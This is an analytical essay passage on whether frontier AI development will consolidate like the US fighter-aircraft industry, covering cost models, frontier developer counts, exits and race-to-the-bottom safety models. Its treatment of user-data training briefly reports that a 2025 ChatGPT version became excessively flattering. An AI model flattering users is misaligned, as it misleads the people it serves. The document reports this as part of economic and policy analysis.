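| 100 times | 5.1 |
| 1,000 times | 6.8 |

The cheaper it is to buy an advantage, the fewer firms survive, because each has more reason to outspend the rest.

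These figures are not precise predictions. Stewart points out in *Sunk Cost and Market Structure*, a review of the book, that Sutton saw that results of this kind are sensitive to the details of the equations, so he looked for conclusions that hold under many different assumptions. The main one is a floor on market concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. When firms choose their fixed costs, concentration can't fall below that floor even in a huge market, though it can easily be higher.

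### Which case fits fighters and which fits AI

AI is mostly the second case. Developers spend billions of dollars a year on research to get ahead of each other, or to avoid falling behind. The technology itself doesn't require them to spend that much, and algorithmic progress keeps reducing the cost of any given ability.

Fighters are harder to classify. In Kirkpatrick's account, governments compete with each other over the quality of their fighters. The Pentagon decides how good the next fighter must be and pays for most of its development. An aircraft company's cost of staying in the business is therefore closer to the first case, where technology sets the cost, except that the customer's demands also help set it.

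If AI developers' spending rises with their market, the number of firms should stay roughly level, and the figures so far are consistent with that. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market was worth $3 billion in 2023. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI alone were taking in more than $100 billion a year, about 36 times as much. Over three years, the cost of the largest training runs would have grown about 14-fold on its long-term trend, while Anthropic's computing bill would have grown 64-fold at its recent rate. With these figures, √(S/F) implies that the number of firms the market can support is somewhere between 0.75 and 1.6 times what it was in 2023, so it may have fallen or risen but has not collapsed.

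The number of firms the market can support could change quickly. If fixed costs tripled every year and the market only doubled, a market with room for four firms would have room for 3.3 after one year, 2.7 after two and 2.2 after three. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether the required investment or the expected profits will rise faster.

According to Goldstein and Salib, doubling an AI model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computation. If it takes a thousand times the spending, the limit on the number of firms is about seven. But customers pay for the work a model can do, not its test performance, and a small improvement may separate a model that finishes a job from one that fails halfway through. If ten times the spending doubles what a model is worth to customers, the limit is about three firms. Much of the disagreement over how many frontier developers can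 survive is about how much more spending it takes to double a model's value, which is very uncertain.

Running costs also affect how many firms a market can support. Ellison describes a result by Sutton and Avner Shaked for products that differ in quality. If a better product costs hardly any more to make per copy, every customer should buy the best one, and the market has room for only a few firms even when fixed costs are tiny. If better products cost much more to make per copy, customers with simple needs buy cheaper ones, and many firms can specialise.

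AI fits both cases to some extent, but the second seems to be getting more relevant. *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, a blog post by thomaaaskirk, reports that Anthropic's Fable model used so many tokens that the company changed how it charges. The OECD's June 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, finds that the number of developers offering the best quality at some price rose from two to eight in three years. Some of those eight make cheap models that are far from the best overall, as we would expect if developers were specialising.

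### How the two markets differ

The most important difference is where the money comes from. A company that builds a better fighter can take orders from a competitor, but a better fighter doesn't increase the Pentagon's budget. A better AI model can take over work that companies now pay people to do. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* suggests that the potential market may eventually be the entire economy. If that is right, AI developers can keep paying rising fixed costs for much longer than aircraft companies could, though not forever.

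When an industry has one main buyer, that buyer can influence how many sellers remain. The Pentagon could see that its choices were shaping the industry, and it first encouraged mergers, then helped to stop one. No AI customer has that much influence. A business choosing between Claude and ChatGPT has little reason to consider whether this will leave a third developer with enough revenue to train its next model. Antitrust authorities can block a merger, but they can't make customers buy from a struggling company.

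Losing is also a smaller setback in AI. A company that loses a fighter competition may wait decades for another, while a developer with the second-best AI model can keep selling it and try again within months. The OECD finds that models usually stay among the best for their price for only a few months. Being able to recover quickly should help more companies survive, as long as investors or customers will fund the next attempt.

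The cost of making one more copy doesn't appear in √(S/F), so a high cost per aircraft doesn't by itself reduce the number of firms. But it does affect how strongly firms compete on price. A fighter company can't suddenly double its output to take a competitor's customers, whereas an AI developer with spare chips can serve thousands of new customers almost at once and has a strong incentive to cut prices until those chips are in use.

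Few developers now have chips to spare, which limits how fast they can take customers from each other. The basic formula is therefore a reasonable description of the market. If chips became plentiful, developers could start a price war, and fewer of them might survive.

### Whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly

Suppose that C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and that two firms could split the work into Q₁ and Q₂. The industry is a natural monopoly if one firm's cost is lower:

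C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Almost any product with a fixed cost and a steady running cost meets this condition. Goldstein and Salib's rough figures for ChatGPT are $1 billion for training and $5 billion for answering users. One developer could do both for $6 billion. Two that each trained a model to serve the same users would spend $7 billion in total, and four would spend $9 billion. The argument is about whether this duplication costs enough to force companies out.

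The legal scholar Tejas Narechania made the case for natural monopoly in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. According to Goldstein and Salib, he argued that the average computing cost per query falls as a system handles more queries. A popular system also collects more data from its users, which improves it and attracts more users. A small early lead could therefore grow until nobody can catch up.

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* adds that computing power, data and skilled researchers are all scarce, so the first companies to secure them have an advantage. It applies the argument only to the most capable models and predicts strong competition among the rest.

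By late 2024, Korinek and Vipra had become less certain. They still saw rising investment as "a growing force towards natural monopoly", but thought a growing market might offset it. They also warned against taking comfort from fierce competition. Many digital platform markets went through years of such competition in the early 2000s, with large losses for everyone involved, before a shake-out left one or a few dominant companies.

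Goldstein and Salib reject the whole idea. Their first objection is that training costs are small compared with revenue, about a thirteenth in OpenAI's case. In the basic formula, each of N firms has 1/N of its revenue available for fixed costs, so that ratio would leave room for about 13 firms.

But that ratio leaves out most research spending. If half of Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter of 2026 went on research, research computing took 29% of its revenue, which leaves room for three firms. If only a fifth did, the share was 12%, which leaves room for eight. Including research salaries would lower both estimates of the number of firms, which are already far below 13.

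Their second objection, that latecomers can catch up cheaply, is more convincing. Goldstein and Salib argue that if the cost of laying railway track had halved every eight months in the 19th century, a second railway could soon have opened beside the first and competed with it on price. The OECD's figures support this objection. The number of companies developing language models rose from nine in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, while prices for a given quality fell by nearly 80%.

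Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes it even cheaper to follow the leaders. But Goldstein and Salib point out that a leading developer can charge high prices only for work that no open-weight model can do. The faster others catch up, the less revenue leaders have to fund frontier research. Fast followers can therefore increase the number of companies selling AI while reducing the number that can afford to build the best models.

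The two sides are now fairly close on user data. Goldstein and Salib argue that developers mainly improve models through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, so they need good training environments more than they need users. They add that too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse. In 2025, for example, OpenAI found that a version of ChatGPT had become excessively flattering. Korinek and Vipra agree that user data is not the main source of improvement. User data could become important again for work that is hard to simulate. Goldstein and Salib give the example of an AI system that learns an electrician's job by watching a person through a camera and directing them.

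Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback loop that doesn't need users. A developer with the best model can use it to write code and do research, which helps the developer build its next model sooner. If this effect is strong, the leader could pull further ahead with each generation, especially if it keeps its best model to itself. The main limit on this effect is that further progress may get harder. The frequent changes of leader suggest that the effect hasn't been decisive so far, but it should get stronger as models do more of the research.

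Goldstein and Salib's last objection is that AI products aren't interchangeable. Some people prefer Claude's personality, or use Claude for code and ChatGPT for mathematics, so a company might pay for both. The evidence has changed. In November 2024, users comparing answers preferred OpenAI's top model to Anthropic's only 57.7% of the time, and Korinek and Vipra reported that prices barely covered running costs. No company can recover its research costs at such prices. By 2026, thomaaaskirk could cite estimates that Anthropic kept 70% of its revenue after paying for the computing that served its customers.

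In the basic formula, a margin of 70% would mean fewer than two equal competitors, but Anthropic has more than that. Either customers see bigger differences between models than they did in 2024, or the chip shortage is holding prices up. Bigger differences would help several developers survive for a long time, while the shortage would prop up prices only until it ended.

The analysis so far treats developers as separate from the companies that supply them. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan 2025) argues that the large technology companies can decide which developers succeed because they control computing power, data and the products through which people use AI. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis. That keeps their argument clear, but even if the market for models is not a natural monopoly, it could end up with few developers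 because a handful of suppliers decide who gets chips.

The two sides also disagree about what to do. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* suggests that governments may need to regulate the leading developers like public utilities, with rules on price and quality. Goldstein and Salib think this would be a disaster in a field where even experts can't predict which methods will work. They argue that the progress from competing bets is worth far more than the duplicated spending, and that some market power is useful because companies need profits to reward research. Corrigan agrees that too much competition can discourage research, but warns that a monopoly can suppress inventions. AT&T's telephone monopoly paid for Bell Labs, which invented the answering machine, but AT&T held it back for fear of hurting its own business.

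The leading developers may struggle most if progress slows. They can charge more now because their models are better. thomaaaskirk expects that in a slowdown, cheaper models would catch up, and customers who can switch by changing one setting would do so. Prices would then fall towards the cost of running a model. Plenty of companies could stay in business running open-weight models at that price, since they would have no research to pay for, but very few could afford to develop a new model.

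## How many companies build frontier models, and why some stop

Several well-funded companies stopped trying to build leading AI models in 2024 and 2025, and most cited the cost. Others began at about the same time, so the number of frontier developers hasn't clearly fallen. In November 2026 there were three to eight, depending on what counts as the frontier.

### Counting by score

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into its Intelligence Index. The table gives the best score for each of the top ten developers in late November 2026. The scores come from the company's *LLM Leaderboard* and a third-party copy of its data, *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*.

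| Developer | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62.2 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 61.5 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder Full | 49.9 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46.6 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen4 Max | 42.8 |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Grok 4.7 | 35 |
| Tencent (China) | Hy4 | 34.6 |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4.1 Flash | 32.4 |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.3 | 32 |

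Three developers are within 10 points of the leader, five are within 20, and eight have more than half the leader's score. The count of five depends on the choice of Meta model. Artificial Analysis' *Meta* does not list Muse Wonder Full among the models the company offers, and the ordinary Muse Wonder scores 44, 21 points behind the leader.

The biggest gap in the table is just below Google. Any cutoff between 50 and 61 gives three companies, so three is the least arbitrary count on this test.

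Comparisons between models also depend on the choice of test. When Artificial Analysis switched to harder tests in October 2026, the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model immediately widened from 3 points to 12. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), by Kan, Megalaa and their colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis, uses different tests, which concentrate on work such as chip design and finance. It ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2.

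In the summer, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported that the number of developers scoring above 50 on its index had risen from two to six in six weeks. A similar change of test probably explains part of this increase. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) had already reported a score of 52 for Meta's model, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so four developers were above 50 on the version of the index then in use.

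Google was not among the six companies in July. In early September its best model ranked tenth, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026), and people in the industry were asking whether it could still catch up. Eight weeks later it released a model within a few points of the best. A count from a single month is therefore a poor guide to which companies can build a frontier model.

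### Counting by time and by computing power

Under a second rule, a developer counts if its best model is at least as good as the best model of six months earlier. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the index of the time when it was released on 9 June 2026, and it led by four points, so the previous best was about 56. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, and Meta's Muse Wonder Full has since beaten Moonshot's newest model. With Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, at least five developers meet this rule.

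A third rule is to count the companies that have trained a model with more than a set amount of computation. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5, 3.3 × 10²⁵ for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Google and Meta have also passed the threshold, so the count is at least six.

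The next table applies all three rules to earlier years. Today's index did not exist then, so the scores for 2020 and 2023 come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

| Rule | End of 2020 | End of 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 points of the best score | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| As good as the best model of six months earlier | 1 | 1 or 2 | at least 5 |
| More than 10²⁵ operations | 0 | 3 | at least 6 |

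In 2020 the two developers were OpenAI, with GPT-3, and Google, with T5. The Allen Institute for AI had adapted T5 into a system that beat GPT-3 on the exam. In late 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Models from Inflection, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba scored between 77% and 80%, and one from the Chinese start-up 01.AI missed the 10-point limit by a tenth of a point. Nobody had clearly matched GPT-4, although Google had announced Gemini Ultra, which it said was better.

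The drop from five to three is not strong evidence of consolidation, because 10 points on MMLU are not equivalent to 10 points on the newer index. With a 20-point limit for 2026, the number would have stayed at five. The rise from zero to six is not strong evidence of the opposite, because a fixed threshold gets easier to pass every year as chips improve and budgets grow.

A higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations would include xAI, whose latest model scores 35, but could leave out some of the best models in the world. Of the models with estimates given above, only xAI's Grok 4 used more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's chief science officer says most of the company's 2026 models did not exceed that amount.

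Computing power is a poor guide to ability for followers too. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's total. It scores 146.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while Grok 4, which is five months older, scores 147.4, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Why developers left

On the 2023 exam, Inflection came second to OpenAI. It had raised $1.3 billion that June from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection then turned to adapting models for businesses. Its new chief executive, Sean White, later said it would not try to compete with companies building ever larger training systems.

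Cost was only part of the reason Inflection stopped building frontier models. Its main product, Pi, was a free chatbot, and the company had no obvious way to pay for the next model. The UK's competition authority decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, even though Microsoft had not bought the company, and then cleared it.

Adept, which was building AI agents for office work, had raised more than $400 million when Amazon hired its chief executive and several co-founders in June 2024. Adept said that to keep building its own general models, it would have had to devote much of its attention to raising money, and that it preferred to concentrate on its product.

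Character.AI is the clearest case of a company that stopped building frontier models because of cost. Google hired its founders in August 2024 in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Dominic Perella, who took over as interim head, told the Financial Times that training frontier models had become so expensive that even a very large start-up would struggle to fund it. The company also said it could now use other developers' models, which had not been available when it began.

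In China, 01.AI stopped training very large models around the beginning of 2025 and moved staff to a joint laboratory with Alibaba. 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, argued that only the biggest companies could afford such models. 01.AI then sold business software that used DeepSeek's models.

Baichuan, another Chinese start-up, cut back its general AI work in 2025 to focus on medicine. Its founder, Wang Xiaochuan, said the company had taken on too many things at once. Baichuan still trains medical models, so this looks more like a choice of market than an exit forced by cost. A company with more money, though, might have been able to do both.

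xAI has not left the business. SpaceX absorbed it in February 2026, and both companies already belonged largely to Elon Musk. Musk's stated reason was that AI would need more electricity than the ground could supply, so the data centres should go into orbit. The merger also gave a company with very large losses access to SpaceX's money. Cost is a plausible motive here, but not the one that Musk gave.

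Cost was the main stated reason for stopping at Adept, Character.AI and 01.AI, and probably one of several at Inflection. Companies have an incentive to blame cost, because it sounds better than admitting that their product wasn't selling. The founders of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI also had attractive offers from much larger companies. Still, all four companies stopped while the market was growing very fast. There are few clear cases of this among fighter makers, because most of them disappeared when their customer was cutting its orders.

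The US departures also strengthened the remaining competitors, much as the aircraft mergers did. Noam Shazeer, one of Character.AI's founders, became a technical leader of Google's Gemini models. Inflection's Mustafa Suleyman took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI, and Adept's David Luan ran a research lab at Amazon.

Unlike an aircraft company without a fighter, Character.AI and 01.AI could stay in business after they stopped developing frontier models, because they could sell AI products built on other companies' good models instead of training their own from scratch. These cheap models help some developers catch up, but they may also give others a reason to stop trying.

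### Who entered, and who came back

DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023. DeepSeek is owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, and Moonshot is a start-up that depends on outside investors. By July 2026, Moonshot had the third-best model on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of every model from Google and Meta. It has since fallen to fifth among developers but remains ahead of Alibaba and Tencent, which are far larger companies.

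Meta dropped out of contention and came back. It released no major model for a year after Llama 4 in April 2025, and spent part of that time reorganising its AI work into a new laboratory. The first result, Muse Spark, put Meta fourth among developers in April 2026. Stratechery called it "in the game", though not the state of the art. Meta had made Llama's parameters public, but it did not release Muse Spark's.

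Newer laboratories are much further behind. Thinking Machines, which former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati founded in 2025, scored 13 with one of its first models and 30.7 with a successor in November 2026. Reflection, which two former Google DeepMind researchers founded in 2024, scored 17.7 with its first entry. Both had raised about $2 billion by the end of 2025, evidently enough to build a usable model but not one near the frontier.

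Large companies from other industries have also joined. Xiaomi, best known for phones, scores about 30, and the state-owned operator China Mobile scores 19.

### What keeps followers in the market

Distillation lets a follower skip much of the work of discovering how to do something. In a statement quoted by Stratechery, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It says the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

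A rough calculation shows why this is attractive. If each exchange produced 5,000 tokens, the total would be 80 billion. At $40 per million tokens, the price of output from Claude Fable 5.2, they would cost $3.2 million. That is less than 2% of the $225 million estimated earlier for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. (The length of the exchanges is a guess, and the accounts used older models, so the actual bill was different.)

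Distillation can't be the whole explanation. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding and command-line use that is one of the nine in the index. A distilled model would not normally beat the model it was distilled from, so Moonshot must have learned to do at least some things itself.

Followers also learn from each other. DeepSeek has published detailed accounts of its methods, and anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and continue training it. Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company, built its Quasar 1.2 on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Quasar scores 23 to GLM's 32, so the adaptation did not improve the model's overall ability, but Multiverse did not have to develop a large model from scratch.

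Followers can also rent chips instead of buying them, although a start-up still has to pay the monthly bill before it has any customers.

Several followers belong to rich companies. Of the eight developers that score more than half as much as Anthropic, five (Google, Meta, Alibaba, SpaceX and Tencent) earn money from other businesses. The other three are OpenAI, Moonshot and Anthropic itself. By contrast, Inflection, Adept, Character.AI, 01.AI and Baichuan were all independent start-ups.

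Stratechery points out another advantage for Meta. Microsoft, Amazon and Google must choose between using their chips themselves and renting them to customers. Meta has no cloud business, so it gives up less by using its chips for a free consumer product. It can also pay for that product with advertising.

Government money matters most in China. Z.ai, for example, has taken investment from funds owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. A city government may care more about hosting a national champion than about quick profits, so it could keep supporting a developer that private investors would abandon.

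### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index. It had previously measured a gap of three months and 7 points. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this is also a rough measure of the gap between China and the United States.

Four months is probably too low. Epoch's trend shows the frontier rising 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point rise takes almost seven months. Epoch also compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

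The lag varies among models released in April 2026. For each one, the table lists an earlier model with a similar or slightly better score on Epoch's index.

| Model | Score | Comparable earlier model | Score | Months between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse Spark | 155.1 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.3 | 2 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 5 |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | OpenAI's GPT-5 | 150.0 | 8 |

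Open-weight models also tend to be more than four months behind the frontier when measured on particular skills. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model was 6–7 months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a UK government institute put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months.

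Semafor's headline suggests that the gap between open and closed models is closing, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says it widened slightly between October 2025 and the spring. Both may be right, since one concerns cyber capabilities and the other overall ability. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warns that reducing the gap to a single measure hides which abilities open models match. He expects open models to keep chasing closed ones indefinitely.

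A lag of four to eight months is short compared with the time it takes to develop a new fighter, which can be more than ten years. Companies behind the frontier can usually offer customers something close to the best model from several months earlier.

### What could push them out

Followers often compete by charging less, but the leaders now compete on price too. The next table shows the cost of an average task in the index at each developer's list prices. The figures come from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, its Meta page and its page on Claude Fable 5.2.

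| Model | Developer | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | $26.54 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI | 51 | $0.96 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 | $3.68 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 | $0.41 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 | $0.14 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 35 | $6.18 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 32 | $0.60 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 32 | $5.01 |

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have a model that no other model beats on both score and cost. DeepSeek's model costs about a forty-fourth as much to use as Anthropic's best, but Meta's Muse Ember scores higher than DeepSeek's model for less than a quarter of what DeepSeek's costs. OpenAI's Terra also scores higher than Moonshot's model for about a quarter of the cost. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, scores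 57.

This is a change from July, when Kimi K3 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 for roughly half the price. A follower that is neither better nor cheaper has to give customers another reason to choose it. Open-weight developers let customers run the model on their own machines and keep their data there. That may keep people using the models, but it doesn't necessarily earn the developer any money.

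The leading developers would also like to stop distillation. Stratechery argues that they want to because cheap copies hold down the prices they can charge, and because customers who run those copies compete with them for scarce chips. A developer can close suspicious accounts or hide the reasoning behind its model's answers, but it can't easily sell answers to the public while keeping them from its rivals.

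The leading company can, however, keep its best model off the open market, as Anthropic at first did with Mythos in April 2026. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first but noted that nobody could use it at the time. thomaaaskirk writes that the US government had imposed export controls on the model over fears that people would use it for cyberattacks. Followers can't learn from a model's answers if they never see them, so long delays before release would tend to put them further behind.

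The lag could grow faster still if a private model also sped up its owner's research. Using Epoch's figures, suppose the leader began to improve at 28 points a year instead of 14, while a follower 8 points behind continued at 14. After one year the gap would be 22 points, or about 19 months of progress at the follower's pace. Nothing like that has happened so far, as Moonshot and Google both caught up considerably during 2026.

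Chip controls are the most immediate threat to Chinese developers. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Earlier controls restricted chip exports to China, but Chinese developers could still rent the same chips in other countries. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

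Longer waits between releases would put a developer considerably further behind the leader. For example, a developer might release a model every six months, each four months behind the leader when it comes out. Its best model becomes more outdated between releases, so it is seven months behind on average. If the wait doubles to a year, the average rises to ten months, and the gap reaches 16 months just before each release. This assumes that each new model would still be only four months behind when it came out, which is optimistic for a company with fewer chips.

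Moonshot could survive in China as a supplier of good but older models, particularly if the rule slows its Chinese competitors equally. But it would probably stop being a frontier developer by any of the definitions above except the fixed computing threshold. Its exit would have little to do with the rising cost of training, because a government would have cut off its supplies, which never happened to an American fighter company.

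### Whether AI repeats the aircraft pattern

No company joined RAND's list of combat-aircraft prime contractors between 1945 and 2003. Frontier AI, by contrast, has recent entrants such as Anthropic, founded in 2021, and Moonshot, which reached third place in the world a little over three years after its founding. AI companies have also lost their position and regained it within months, as Google did in the autumn of 2026. Fighter makers can't recover that quickly because new programmes are too rare.

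Frontier AI may be more like the aircraft industry of the 1930s, when growing demand and cheap designs drew in new companies, than the industry in the decades after 1945. The earlier period ended when jets made fighters much harder to develop and the government started fewer programmes. AI models have already become far more expensive, but customers keep spending more and followers can still copy much of what the leaders do.

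The top of the market looks more settled. In January 2026, The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported scores of 50 for OpenAI, 49 for Anthropic and 48 for Google. In November the same three were again close together and well ahead of everyone else. But xAI, a newcomer founded in 2023, held first place on the Artificial Analysis index for about a month in 2025 with Grok 4, until OpenAI released GPT-5. A few stable years would not prove much either, since the aircraft industry once kept the same number of fighter makers for more than a decade, then lost five of them in about four years.

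In both industries, companies with other sources of income have been able to survive setbacks for longer than specialists. Boeing could wait more than 23 years for another fighter contract, and Meta could go a year without a major model. Specialists such as Fairchild and Adept had much less time. If AI does consolidate, independent start-ups will probably be the first to stop building frontier models, while a developer with a profitable parent could continue long after its models had stopped covering their costs.

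## Whether fewer developers are easier to oversee

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were well ahead of other AI developers in November 2026. If rising costs left only those three, a government would have fewer companies to inspect, and the companies could agree on limits more easily. The government would also have fewer alternatives when one of them refused a demand. Both effects occur in the defence industry. But much of the Pentagon's power over aircraft makers comes from being their main customer, and no government buys that much from an AI developer.

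### The case for fewer developers

An agency with 60 qualified inspectors could assign 20 to each of three developers, but only seven or eight to each if there were eight. With fewer developers, it could also gather all their leaders in one room. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump and the heads of six AI and chip companies signed a safety accord at one White House table in September 2026. By comparison, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* recounts that the Pentagon's 1993 dinner for defence contractors needed places for about two dozen executives.

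Small groups also find it easier to keep agreements. Economists usually show this with price cartels, but the same reasoning applies to an agreement to develop AI more slowly. Suppose n companies share a market equally. One that breaks the agreement takes the whole market for a year, after which the agreement collapses and nobody makes a profit. If each company values next year's profit at δ times this year's, keeping the agreement pays when:

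(1/n) × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

With three companies, each has to value next year's profit at 67% or more of this year's to keep to an agreement. With eight, each has to value it at 87.5% or more, so a fairly impatient company would cheat. This result assumes that a company that cheats can lose later profits as punishment. If a one-year lead in AI were permanent, the threat of punishment would deter nobody, however few companies there were.

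Fewer rivals may also mean less pressure to cut safety work. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how a company that spends less on safety improves its position in a race, which gives the other companies a reason to do the same. In the worst case, they all keep cutting until winning is barely worth it.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) is the best-known formal version of this argument. In its model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

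A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins. A large µ means ability matters much more than cutting corners.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all of them choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has made a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

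s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The next table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the formulas with µ = 2 and e = 1.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 8 | 75% | 78% | 78% |

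With these values, having fewer teams is safer in every column. This pattern can fail at other values, when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams, 3.1% with three and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

The table also shows that the race becomes more dangerous when developers know more about their rivals, because a leader that sees a competitor close behind takes fewer precautions. Laws that make developers publish what their models can do could therefore increase the danger. Having a regulator collect the same information confidentially would avoid this, but the public would then have to trust the regulator.

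The model assumes that there is a single race with a single finish, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) drops the second assumption. In its model, a catastrophe at any developer destroys them all. Each developer considers only its own share of the danger it adds, but keeps the whole benefit of arriving early. The table covers the period in which AI goes from automating AI engineering to surpassing the best human scientists.

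| Developers | Computing power spent on making models more capable | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Any number, under one binding rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The size of these numbers means little, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model until three racing developers used half of their computing power for research. The useful results are the direction of the effects and the comparison between the last row and the others, which shows that a rule that binds everyone achieves far more than going from three developers to two.

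Gan also assumes that each developer has the same computing power regardless of the number of developers. In a real merger, the two remaining companies would probably take over the third's chips. By Gan's formula, two developers with 50% more chips each, devoting the same share to research, would get through the period in about 25 months instead of 28. They would still be slower than three racing developers, but part of the benefit would disappear.

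### Why a last supplier is hard to punish

Neither model includes a government. A government that wants a developer to change has to threaten something, and the threat works only if the government could afford to carry it out. Suppose the government threatens to stop using a developer's AI, and the developer's refusal to change costs the government $100 million a year. If switching to a rival would cost $20 million a year, the government should switch, and the developer knows it. If there is no rival and doing without the AI would cost $1 billion, the developer can safely ignore the threat.

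Fines are less disruptive than boycotts because a company can pay a fine and keep supplying its product. An order to withdraw an unsafe model cuts off supply, as a boycott does, and the disruption grows as more of the economy depends on that model.

A regulator with few companies to watch also has less to compare. If one of eight developers reports no dangerous incidents and the other seven report several each, the first one probably isn't looking very hard. If there are only two developers and their reports differ, the regulator can't easily tell which report is unusual. The US government already has trouble judging models on its own. Its lawyers argued in 2026 that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them like hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

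Finally, officials may come to share their supplier's interests. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that nine AI companies with defence business increased their spending on defence lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, they and their employees gave about 60% more to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy. Several senior defence officials came from technology companies or their investors.

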